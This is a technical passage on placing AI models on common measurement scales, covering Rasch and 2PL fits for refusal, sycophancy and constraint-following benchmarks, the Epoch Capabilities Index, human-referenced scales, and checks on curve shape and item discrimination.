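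The researchers planned to run every model on every item 40 times, for a total of 180,000 replies per scale. To reduce this number, they first ran 14 trials and dropped an item if each model had either passed all 14 or failed all 14. This saved 15% of the trials on average. A model that passes an item 20% of the time would fail all 14 trials only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so the shortcut loses few useful items.

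An item became an anchor if at least one of the nine models passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. The researchers compared this filter with 14 alternatives, including several based on the average pass rate. The average can look acceptable even when no model has close to an even chance of passing. For example, it is 89% if eight models always pass an item and one always fails. Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty of such an item as unidentifiable. A Rasch fit would actually return a finite difficulty, because the item has both passes and failures. But on the refusal scale it would also predict that the failing model passes most of the time, so the item is still a bad anchor.

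The researchers then fitted the Rasch model to the remaining items and set the average score of the nine models to zero. To test the result, they removed each reference model in turn and refitted the other eight:

| Scale | Anchors kept, of 500 | Range of the nine models' scores | Median change in an anchor's difficulty | Largest change in a removed model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 293 | −0.76 to 1.05 | 0.115 | 0.034 |
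| Answering harmless requests | 299 | −1.27 to 0.81 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Following constraints | 183 | −1.25 to 0.96 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 416 | −2.44 to 2.18 | 0.091 | 0.082 |

The anchors also kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. As with the 12-model study by Sun and colleagues, any two of these fits share most of their models, which makes high agreement likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add a more informative check, in which they simulated replies that followed the Rasch model exactly and repeated the removals. The median changes in the real data were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in the simulations, so chance alone does not explain them. On each scale, at least one anchor moved by more than 10 logits. Such an anchor has little effect among hundreds of others, but it could distort the results of an adaptive test that uses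 only a few dozen items.

A new model first takes an adaptive test on the anchors, with their difficulties fixed. If its score falls outside the range of the reference models, few anchors are close to its level, so the method creates new ones. A search program tries combinations of requests and modifications on the new model and gives each a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 0 at 100%. The program then tries more combinations similar to those with high rewards. It needs only the model's replies, so it also works on models available only through a company's servers.

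These new items do not yet have difficulty estimates on the scale. The nine reference models attempt each item 40 times, and the researchers estimate the items' difficulties while holding the nine models' scores fixed. This puts the new items on the same scale as the old anchors.

To test the search, the researchers ran it on each of the nine reference models as if it were new, aiming for 50 items per model. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's score and the average difficulty of its items. The correlations were still 0.82 to 0.97 when the researchers calibrated each item without the model it was made for. Predictions for individual items were much less accurate, with a typical error in pass rate of between 14 and 34 percentage points. Chance in 40 trials accounts for about 8 points. The worst case was a distilled DeepSeek model on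 harmful requests. It passed the items the search picked about half the time, but the fitted scale predicted an average pass rate of 83%.

The most demanding test used five models from families outside the reference panel. Across the four scales this gave 20 scores, and seven fell outside the panel's range. Within the range, the adaptive test differed from a test on all the anchors by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the scale. Wang and colleagues completed the extra step for six of the seven scores outside it:

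| Model and scale | All anchors | Adaptive test | All anchors plus new items | Adaptive test plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusing harmful requests | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusing harmful requests | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, answering harmless requests | −2.20 | −1.81 | −2.22 | −2.34 |
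| Falcon-H1R-7B, following constraints | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting sycophancy | 3.13 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

The new items brought the two estimates closer together in five of the six cases, though only barely for phi-4. Some of this agreement is automatic, since both estimates now include the same new items. The estimates in the last two columns still differ by 0.12 to 0.61 logits, while the reported standard errors are all below 0.05. Those standard errors are calculated as if the item difficulties were known exactly and the Rasch model were correct, so they greatly understate the real uncertainty.

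Part of the reason is that Falcon scores far above the reference models. Its score for refusing harmful requests is about 3.3, so an item suited to it has a difficulty of about 3.3. The strongest reference model, at 1.05, would pass that item about 10% of the time, or 4 times in 40, and the weakest would pass it less than once in 40. The estimated difficulty therefore depends on a few passes and on the assumed shape of the curve far from its middle. Adding a stronger model to the reference panel would help more than running more trials with the same nine models.

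The last row of the table shows another risk. The adaptive test gave Phi-4-reasoning-plus a score of 1.78 for resisting sycophancy, which is inside the panel's range, but the full set of anchors gave it 3.13, which is well outside. A rule based only on the adaptive score would not have triggered new items.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation controls every prompt and trial, but much of the public record of AI progress consists only of average scores that different groups reported for different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts these averages on one scale by fitting them all together. The research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did the work, and Google DeepMind also paid for it.

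They treat each benchmark as a single item with a fractional score and fit the 2PL formula, with its assumption of linear scaling. In their notation, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope has a slightly different meaning here because it depends on how much the questions within the benchmark vary in difficulty. If some questions are very easy and others very hard, the average score rises slowly with capability and α is small.

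The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, a chain of other models and benchmarks can link a 2023 model to a 2025 model even if the two share no benchmark. To strengthen these links, the researchers left out every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

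The researchers fixed the scale's zero point and unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. WinoGrande tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. With these settings, a model's capability is the log-odds of its predicted WinoGrande score. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to a predicted score of 83%, and GPT-5 had 2.65, or 93%. These scores are fairly close, and most of the evidence for the gap between the two models comes from harder benchmarks.

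When a single benchmark sets the scale, a change in its slope relative to the other benchmarks' slopes rescales the differences between all models. If new data made WinoGrande's relative slope 20% steeper, resetting it to 1 would stretch those differences by 20%. The ranking would not change, but capabilities estimated before and after the new data would no longer be comparable.

The same fit can estimate a benchmark's difficulty poorly when nearly all models fail it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. The same problem arises with individual items that are far too hard for the reference panel.

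Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its current form no longer depends on WinoGrande. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a Bayesian fit first makes the difficulties of all the benchmarks add up to zero and sets the geometric mean of their slopes to 1. This spreads the job of fixing the scale over the whole collection. A straight-line conversion then gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet an index of 130 and GPT-5 an index of 150:

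index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

For example, in the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 had 2.65 and GPT-4 had 1.60. On a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-4 would score 130 + 20 × (−0.21/0.84), or 125.

The two reference models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only set the numbers on the scale, unlike the nine in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which calibrate items. Shared models and benchmarks connect the ECI data. Each reference model still needs an exact description, including its reasoning setting. A reply in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, while the 2.65 in the paper is for the high setting.

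Epoch AI reports a 90% interval for each model except the two reference models, which have no uncertainty by definition. Uncertainty about the distance between those two carries over to every other model's index, and the effect is larger for models further from the pair. For example, overestimating that distance by 10% would lower an index of 170 to about 166.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit, which gives scores for 264 models. Epoch AI warns that a model's index may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed, because the fit is joint. It also says it may revisit the two reference points. Anyone who quotes an index should therefore give the date of the fit, and compare models within one fit instead of taking their values from pages published months apart.

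Differences in the index depend on the unit but not on the zero point. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used these differences to measure how outdated the models in academic evaluations are. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, which is about half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Two indices with the same name and formula can have different scales. According to a third-party summary page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect these internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

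### Using people as the reference

Readers cannot tell from an index of 150 what a model can do. To make their scale more concrete, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with capability (R² = 0.85). Each additional unit of capability multiplied the time horizon by about 40.

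A more direct method is to calibrate the items on people, as Lalor and colleagues did with online workers. *PATCH* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2024) used a better-defined group, comparing language models with 56 student populations on eighth-grade mathematics from TIMSS, an international school survey. TIMSS samples students systematically, so "the average student" in a participating country refers to an actual population rather than to people who signed up online.

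The comparison assumes that an item measures the same thing in a model as in a student. A student may fail a long word problem through lack of time or attention, while a model may fail it because of how the tokenizer splits numbers. If different items are hard for students and for models, a model's score on the student scale depends heavily on the choice of items. Released school questions are also public, so models may have seen them in training, which makes them weak anchors for the reasons given above.

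Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to extend the reference group to everyone alive. They argue that a scale based on a population of AI models is unstable because the models change quickly. They start from 18 existing scales for separate demands, such as attention, knowledge and spatial reasoning, each with levels from 0 to 5. An item at level L is meant to be one that about one person in B^L would pass. The original scales assume B = 10, so one person in ten passes an item at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2.

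Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how one would perform. They collected items with known human pass rates from school surveys such as PISA and TIMSS, from reasoning tests and from the health study UK Biobank. The models received each item with a description of the people who took the test and their pass rate, and estimated the pass rate for the whole world, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

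To check the method, the researchers had five language models predict the pass rates of a full sample from those of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the best model's predictions were off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the unadjusted subgroup rates. On TIMSS, the models' predictions seem to have been worse than the unadjusted rates. They correlated with the true rates at only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

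TIMSS is the more relevant case because it covers dozens of countries and the scale is meant to cover the whole world. Predicting a sample's results from one of its subgroups is also easier than predicting the world's results from that sample, since the subgroup's answers count toward the sample's total. Romero and colleagues hope that better language models and more data will close the gap. Until then, their world pass rates are best read as rough guesses.

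The estimated pass rates raise doubt about the original scales. To find the right base for each demand, the researchers took the items for which it was the main source of difficulty and measured how quickly the estimated pass rate fell from one level to the next. The base was about 32 for volume (the amount of material to process), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. At level 4, a base of 32 implies that about one person in a million succeeds, while a base of 5.1 implies about one in 680. Two models at level 4 on different scales could therefore compare very differently with people.

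For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, meaning that items at higher levels were hardly any harder for people. Changing the base would not fix those scales, because their levels do not separate easy items from hard ones. The researchers suggest moving some levels down and writing harder items for the top. Even on the steeper scales, the highest levels are difficult to check, because school and reasoning tests rarely include questions that only one person in a million can answer.

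## Checking the assumption of linear scaling

Converting scores from one scale to another assumes that a unit means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Evaluators who call a scale linear may mean that pass rates rise linearly with the latent score, that the log-odds of passing do, or that equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of the thing measured. The IRT formula assumes that the log-odds rise linearly, which rules out linear pass rates. Whether equal steps represent equal amounts is a separate question and harder to settle.

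### Pass rates and log-odds

Under the Rasch model, an AI model that moves up one logit multiplies its odds of passing each item by about 2.7, wherever it starts. The effect on its pass rate depends on the starting point. On items of difficulty 0, a step from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, a step from 2 to 3 adds 7, and a step from 4 to 5 adds 1.

Most pools mix difficulties, which makes the relationship straighter. Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark score as an average over the difficulties of the items, so the same gain in ability can move the score a lot or a little depending on where the items lie. The table compares a pool with every item at difficulty 0 and a pool with items spread evenly from −3 to 3:

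| Step in latent score | Pass rate, all items at 0 | Pass rate, items from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% to 73% | 50% to 65% |
| 2 to 3 | 88% to 95% | 78% to 88% |
| 4 to 5 | 98% to 99% | 95% to 98% |

A steady climb in a pass rate may therefore owe as much to the mix of items as to steady progress.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a benchmark can completely miss a real improvement if the model improves only on problems within a narrow range of difficulty and the benchmark has no items in that range. Repeating the prompts does not help. Such a gain would also violate the Rasch model's assumption that a higher latent score raises the chance of success on every item.

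An evaluator can always make the log-odds on a single item linear by adjusting the spacing of the latent scores. The assumption becomes testable when the same scores must also fit other items. Suppose weak models pass a set of easy items 50% of the time and a set of hard ones 12% of the time, which are log-odds of 0 and −2. If stronger models pass the easy items 98% of the time, or log-odds of about 4, the Rasch model predicts log-odds of 2 on the hard items, or 88%. A pass rate of 70% would count against the Rasch model. The 2PL lets the two sets have different slopes, so testing it takes at least three groups of models. The points should form a straight line when the groups' log-odds on one set are plotted against their log-odds on the other.

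### Why a good fit does not prove equal steps

Suppose an evaluator replaces every latent score θ with K = exp(θ) and every difficulty b with D = exp(b). The Rasch formula becomes:

P = K / (K + D)

Every model still has the same chance of passing every item, so no set of replies can be evidence for one scale over the other. But latent scores of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so two equal steps on the old scale become steps of 1.7 and 4.7 on the new one.

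This matters whenever someone compares gains at different levels. When Ho and colleagues extended their fit to models from before 2023, GPT-3 had a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62 and GPT-5 had 2.61. They observe that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a little less than twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by it. Here are the same three models on two stretched scales, each of which keeps the order of all models and would fit the data equally well with a matching curve:

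| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Later jump divided by earlier jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (the original) | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 1.6 |
| exp(C) | 2.75 | 5.05 | 13.60 | 3.7 |
| 1 − exp(−C) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.7 |

Ho and colleagues suggest that users were less impressed because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. A third possibility is that users judge progress on a different scale. The choice of scale also affects their finding that frontier progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On the exp(C) scale, even steady growth in C would look like an acceleration.

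Followers of Rasch accept that other scales fit equally well, but they argue that the logit scale is special because, apart from changes of zero and unit, it is the only one on which comparing a test-taker with an item is a subtraction. Some of them appeal to the theory of conjoint measurement. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that if two factors, such as ability and difficulty, combine in a sufficiently orderly way, the order of the outcomes is enough to place both on scales with equal intervals. Real data can violate these conditions, so on this view equal steps are an empirical finding.

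Critics respond that subtraction is itself a choice, since the version with K and D describes the same replies using division, as Rasch did in his 1960 book. They also point to the role of noise. If every model passed all the items below its level and failed all the items above it, the replies would show only the order of models and items. The distances between them come from exceptions to this pattern, and it seems strange for a measure of ability to depend on those exceptions.

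A more practical defence is that no science gets its units from data alone. Physicists could measure time on a stretched scale, but their laws of motion would become much more complicated. By this standard, a capability scale is good if it has simple relationships with other quantities. The scale of Ho and colleagues does fairly well, because capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithms of training compute and METR's time horizon, although the fit used neither. This is a good reason to use the scale, but it doesn't show that equal steps on it are equal amounts of capability, because taking the logarithm of compute or time is also a choice.

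Evaluators can avoid most of the trouble by checking whether a conclusion holds on more than one scale. Rankings always do, but claims about how items are distributed may not. Sun and colleagues treat an even spread of difficulty as the neutral default for a benchmark, and found that 10 of their 25 benchmarks departed from it by an average of at least 10% of the difficulty range. That result may depend on the scale. Items at −2, 0 and 2 are evenly spread in logits, but after converting to exp(b), the middle item lies only 12% of the way from the easiest to the hardest.

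### From "roughly linear" scores to an S-curve

Ho and colleagues chose their curve by thinking about pass rates. They suppose that a model's score on a benchmark rises roughly linearly with its capability, unless the benchmark is so easy that the model scores 100% or so hard that it scores 0%. This would give a ramp with a flat floor and ceiling, but they expect the real transitions to be gradual, so they use an S-curve instead. They add that benchmark scores have generally followed a rough S-shape with training compute and over time.

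The logistic S-curve is nearly straight in the middle. Its slope varies by only 16% between pass rates of 30% and 70%. The assumption of linear log-odds therefore matters mostly near the floor and the ceiling, and the argument from "roughly linear" scores does not cover those regions.

The researchers tested the choice of curve by fitting the ramp to the same data and comparing the two in tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest. The ramp explained 86.8% of the variance and the S-curve 86.4%, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. The S-curve's AIC and BIC were each 18 points better. Both curves have 253 parameters, so neither has an advantage in flexibility. Ho and colleagues conclude that the two curves perform similarly well. The choice therefore hardly matters for predicting average scores, but the test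 provides little evidence that log-odds are linear.

The fit varied by benchmark. It explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests multimodal skills, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These errors depend on the developer and would remain with any curve that uses a single capability number. Errors from a badly shaped curve would instead depend on the level of the score.

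Ho and colleagues also checked whether the errors follow a normal distribution. Three statistical tests detected a departure from normality and one did not. Even perfectly normal errors would not show that the curve has the right shape, because predictions could still be too high at one level and too low at another.

"Measuring AI Models on a Common Scale with Large Pools of Prompts" acknowledges that real floors and ceilings may not be at 0% and 100%, because models can guess and benchmarks contain errors. Setting the ceiling too high compresses the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, so a perfect model scores 95%. If the ceiling is set at 100%, models that score 90% and 94% are 0.55 logits apart. If it is set at 95%, the log-odds become ln(score / (0.95 − score)), and the same two models are 1.65 logits apart.

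The flat bottom of the curve helps explain why the researchers think they overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. When nearly all scores are close to zero, least squares does little to correct an estimate that is too high. Suppose a model scores 2% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Raising the estimated difficulty by 1.5 units changes the predicted score to 0.5%, an error of 1.5 percentage points. Lowering it by 1.5 units changes the prediction to 8.4%, an error of 6.4 points. The squared error is 17 times as large when the difficulty is set too low, which may be why the estimates tend to be too high. A few scores between 20% and 80% would determine the difficulty far more precisely than many more scores near zero.

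### How much of the spread near the ceiling is real

The shape of the curve matters most when nearly every reply is a pass, as with the 67 models that Spagliardi and colleagues found to be safe on more than 95% of Anthropic's red-team prompts. These models' latent scores ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

If all the prompts had the same difficulty and a slope of 1, safety rates from 95.7% (43 unsafe replies) to 99.9% (one) would give these log-odds:

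| Unsafe replies in 1,000 | Log-odds of a safe reply | Drop after one more unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

The top and bottom models are 3.8 logits apart, and about three-fifths of that distance comes from the difference between one unsafe reply and ten. A 95% interval for the model with one unsafe reply runs from about 5.2 to 10.6, while the interval for the model with 43 runs from 2.8 to 3.4. So the data show that the first model is safer on these prompts, but the distance between them is very uncertain. The order of models near the top is also weakly supported. If two equally safe models gave six unsafe replies between them, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur 22% of the time.

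The scoring adds to the problem. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if the judge model put it in the highest safety category, so a borderline reply counts the same as a dangerous one. If a model has one unsafe reply and the judge labels a second one borderline, the model's log-odds of a safe reply fall by 0.69.

The distance also depends on the assumed curve. The next table shows how far apart two pass rates are on three curves with about the same steepness in the middle:

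| Curve | From 50% to 60% | From 95.7% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 3.80 |
| Normal | 0.43 | 2.34 |
| Ramp with a flat floor and ceiling | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The curves agree closely in the middle, where data can test them, and disagree by a factor of more than 20 near the ceiling.

Spagliardi and colleagues used a standard normal prior for the models' latent scores, which further complicates the reported numbers. At the resulting estimate, the sum over the items of a(x − P), the slope times the difference between the observed and predicted response, equals the score θ. If the slopes were 1, the fit would predict about seven unsafe replies instead of one for the model at 6.06 (presumably the one with a single unsafe reply). Without the prior, this model's score would therefore be even higher. The prior also makes the score look more precise, because the standard error would be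 about 0.35, compared with about 1 from the single unsafe reply alone.

Under a standard normal distribution, only about 9 of 77 models should score above 1.19, but at least 67 did. The scores are therefore not standard deviations from the average model, although they look like it. The prior on item difficulties, also centred on 0, is probably part of the reason. The replies determine only the gaps between model scores and item difficulties, so if the prior keeps the difficulties from moving far down, the fit has to move the scores up.

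Spagliardi and colleagues report that their fitted curves reproduced each prompt's average safety rate with a typical error of 0.008, the smallest error among their six benchmarks. They describe this as a check on the data used for the fit, not a test on new data. This check is easy to pass when almost every reply is safe, and it does not test how far apart the models are. Harder prompts would help more than a different formula. No model exceeded 95% on AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark of 5,694 prompts in the same study, so the 100% ceiling does not affect those scores.

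### Tendencies for which more is not better

No single S-curve fits an item on which success requires a moderate level of a tendency, such as the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles. Psychometricians have long used "ideal-point" models for such items. In the two-sided formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, l is the item's lower bound and u its upper bound:

P = A × S(a′(θ − l)) × S(a′(u − θ)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

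Without further adjustment, the product would be too low for items with narrow bounds. With bounds of 0 and 1 and a slope of 1, even a model exactly in the middle would pass only 39% of the time. The researchers consider this wrong, because a small margin for bias should not make an unbiased model fail. They therefore make the curve steeper for narrow items and rescale it so that it peaks at 1. With r as half the distance between the bounds:

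a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / S(a′r)²

One of their items asks the model to choose between a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. The yellow car is the best choice. On their scale, positive scores mean a preference for red and negative scores a preference for blue, and the item's bounds are −2 and 2. So r = 2, and with a = 1, a′ = 1.65 and A = 1.08. The formula then gives:

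| Latent score | Chance of choosing the yellow car |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −1 or 1 | 90% |
| −2 or 2 | 54% |
| −3 or 3 | 17% |
| −4 or 4 | 4% |

An ordinary 2PL would give a misleading slope for this item. The slope would be positive among models that prefer blue, because those with higher scores pass more often, negative among models that prefer red, and close to zero in an even mixture. An item with almost no discrimination may therefore still be measuring something.

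With the two-sided formula, a failure does not show whether the model is too high or too low. The model's choice of the red or the blue car would show this, but a score of 0 discards that information. Items with only one effective bound solve the problem, and the battery by Romero and colleagues consists entirely of these. The formula also makes failure impossible at the exact midpoint, so a single careless mistake can push a model's estimate away from the midpoint.

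The bounds are approximate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set each bound at the last whole level where an agent would still choose the best option more than half the time. The point where the agent would choose it exactly half the time lies between that level and the next, so the bounds are probably about half a level too narrow on average.

*Measuring AI Models on a Common Scale with Large Pools of Prompts* tests its method with 1,412 items written for four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and speaking confidently about things one doesn't know (ultracrepidarianism). It gives twelve models system prompts that tell them to show each tendency at one of seven levels, from −3 to +3, and estimates a latent score at each level. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency.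 For seeking company, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9.

A high correlation does not mean that the steps are equal. For GPT-4o on colour preference, the correlation was 0.96, but the measured scores were:

| Instructed level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | −2.83 | −2.32 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 2.85 |

The three middle prompts had nearly the same effect, and most of the change happened between "mild" and "strong". The prompts or the scale may be unevenly spaced, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

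Some estimates failed. For o1 at the lowest level of ultracrepidarianism, the fit gave a score of −13.68 with a standard error of 393. But a small standard error does not guarantee that the curve fits. GPT-4o without a system prompt had a risk-aversion score of −1.34 with a standard error of 0.02, but its measure of fit was slightly below zero, which usually means that the curve predicted no better than a constant pass rate.

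The researchers also tested whether tendencies help predict success on other tasks. They used 360 questions with accompanying text. The text did not answer half of the questions, so a model had to decline those and answer the rest. A separate classifier predicted each model's successes from 18 ratings of the abilities each question required. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the classifier's average accuracy from about 0.68 to 0.69, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, adding ratings for three tendencies improved predictions by 0.019 for benchmarks the classifier had not seen, and by a negligible 0.0015 for new items from benchmarks it had seen.

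These gains are small, and they support the ratings more than the formula, because the classifier was a random forest, which can learn almost any shape of relationship and did not use the two-sided curve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report no test on held-out replies that compares their curve with an ordinary 2PL or with another curve that rises and falls. Such a test would show whether the two-sided shape is needed.

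### Checks to run on the curve

A good first check is to group models by latent score and plot each group's pass rate on an item against the fitted curve. The latent scores should come from the other items, since a reply that helped set the score will tend to agree with it. With 100 models in ten equal groups, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a single item reveals only gross failures such as a falling curve. Combining items with similar difficulties and slopes makes smaller failures much easier to detect.

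Next, the evaluator can sort all the cells of the response matrix by predicted chance of passing and compare predictions with results in each band. The differences should be judged against the variation expected by chance, because small gaps near the ends can be important. If the fit predicts 98% for a band of 400 replies, it expects 392 passes with a standard deviation of 2.8. A result of 380 is only 3 percentage points lower, but it is more than four standard deviations away. The pattern of the differences suggests a cause:

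| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too many passes where the prediction is lowest | Guessing, or a judge that accepts bad replies | Raise the floor of the curve |
| Too few passes where the prediction is highest | Wrong answer keys, or a judge that rejects good replies | Check the items, then lower the ceiling |
| Passes rise and then fall as the latent score increases | Success needs a moderate level of the tendency | Use a two-sided curve, or score the behaviour itself |
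| Differences in opposite directions for different developers | More than one ability or tendency | Use separate scales |

Finally, the evaluator can hide some replies, fit several candidate curves to the rest, and see which curve best predicts the hidden ones. Hiding replies at random mostly tests the middle of the scale, where the curves agree, so the evaluator learns more by hiding the strongest models' replies to the hardest items, or whichever replies the conclusions depend on.

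The measure of error matters too. Suppose a model fails an item after one curve predicted a 95% chance of passing and another predicted 99.9%. The squared errors are nearly the same, at 0.90 and 1.00, but the logarithmic penalty, −ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of passing, more than doubles from 3.0 to 6.9. If a ramp predicts exactly 100%, a single failure makes this penalty infinite. The ramp is therefore unsuitable for individual replies, even though it predicts benchmark averages as well as the S-curve does.

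## Checking that items keep the same measurement strength

Logistic curves can fit every item even if some curves are steeper than others. The Rasch model assumes *equal discrimination*, meaning that all items have the same slope. The 2PL lets slopes differ but still assumes *stable discrimination*, meaning that each item keeps its slope regardless of which models take the test, in which language, or in which year. Evaluators have to check the two assumptions separately, because items with very different slopes may keep those slopes for years.

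### What goes wrong when slopes differ

Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a discrimination of 0.5 and the other has a discrimination of 2. The 2PL formula gives these chances of passing:

| | Item with a = 0.5 | Item with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model at −1 | 38% | 12% |
| Model at +1 | 62% | 88% |

The steep item is harder than the shallower one for the weaker model and easier for the stronger model. The Rasch model cannot describe this, because it gives all items parallel curves on the log-odds scale. If an evaluator calibrates the two items on models at −1, the log-odds of passing are −0.5 for the shallower item and −2 for the steep one, so the steep item looks 1.5 logits harder. On models at +1, it looks 1.5 logits easier. The estimated difficulties therefore depend on which reference models the evaluator chose.

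Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test on each of their eight safety benchmarks to check for equal discrimination, meaning that all items have the same slope. The test checks whether giving each item its own slope improves the fit by more than chance would. For the 296 items from HarmBench, this adds 295 parameters. If all the slopes were equal, twice the gain in log-likelihood would average 295 and would exceed about 335 only 5% of the time. The test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted slopes within each varied about tenfold. These results are a little weaker than they look, because the test's thresholds assume many more test-takers than items, and estimating slopes from fewer than 200 models tends to exaggerate their range.

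Capability items provide firmer evidence. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used about 100 models and two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU has 400 questions in seven. Separate slopes raised the average log-likelihood per reply from −0.426 to −0.389 on MGSM and from −0.180 to −0.127 on Global MMLU. An unnecessary slope would raise the total log-likelihood by about 0.5, or 0.005 per reply with 100 models, so the observed gains were seven to eleven times what chance would produce. The paper also estimated the MGSM slopes separately in two random halves of the models, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.61. If all the slopes were equal, little correlation would be expected.

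Spagliardi and colleagues measured the spread of slopes with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.46 on SimpleSafety, a short screening test with 100 prompts, to 0.97 on the WMDP biology questions. If the slopes follow a log-normal distribution and every item's difficulty matches the model's level, the steepest tenth of the items would provide about 34% of the information at a coefficient of 0.46 and about 64% at 0.97, compared with 10% if all slopes were equal. The WMDP figure comes from only 29 models, so part of that spread is probably estimation error.

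Unequal slopes hardly affect the ranking of models that have all answered a whole benchmark. The 2PL scores of Spagliardi and colleagues had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the plain safety rates on all six benchmarks, and a Rasch ranking would match the safety rates exactly. The assumption of equal slopes matters more when models answer different items, or when a short test relies on a few items.

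### The case for keeping the Rasch model

Wang and colleagues chose the Rasch model for Dynamic Boundary Evaluation because of a property called specific objectivity. If the Rasch model holds, any suitable panel of models gives the same item difficulties, apart from a shift of the whole scale. Under the 2PL, the gap in log-odds between two items can change with the model's level, as in the example above, so it is unclear what it means for one item to be harder than another. Another reason to avoid separate slopes is that nine reference models are far too few to estimate them well.

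Specific objectivity holds only if the items really have equal slopes, which is the weakness in this argument. Fitting the Rasch model to items with unequal slopes does not make their difficulties independent of the panel.

Wang and colleagues also compare the Rasch model with the 2PL and 3PL on held-out data. This can show which model predicts replies best, but it doesn't settle the argument about comparability. Someone who values specific objectivity might accept slightly worse predictions to keep it. Good predictions for one panel also don't guarantee that the difficulties will suit another.

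A more direct test is to calibrate the same items on a panel of weak models and a panel of strong ones. If the gaps in difficulty between items stay about the same, the Rasch model is a reasonable choice for that pool. If they change, the evaluator can estimate a separate slope for each item or remove the items whose relative difficulty changed. Removing items keeps the scale simple but may change what it measures.

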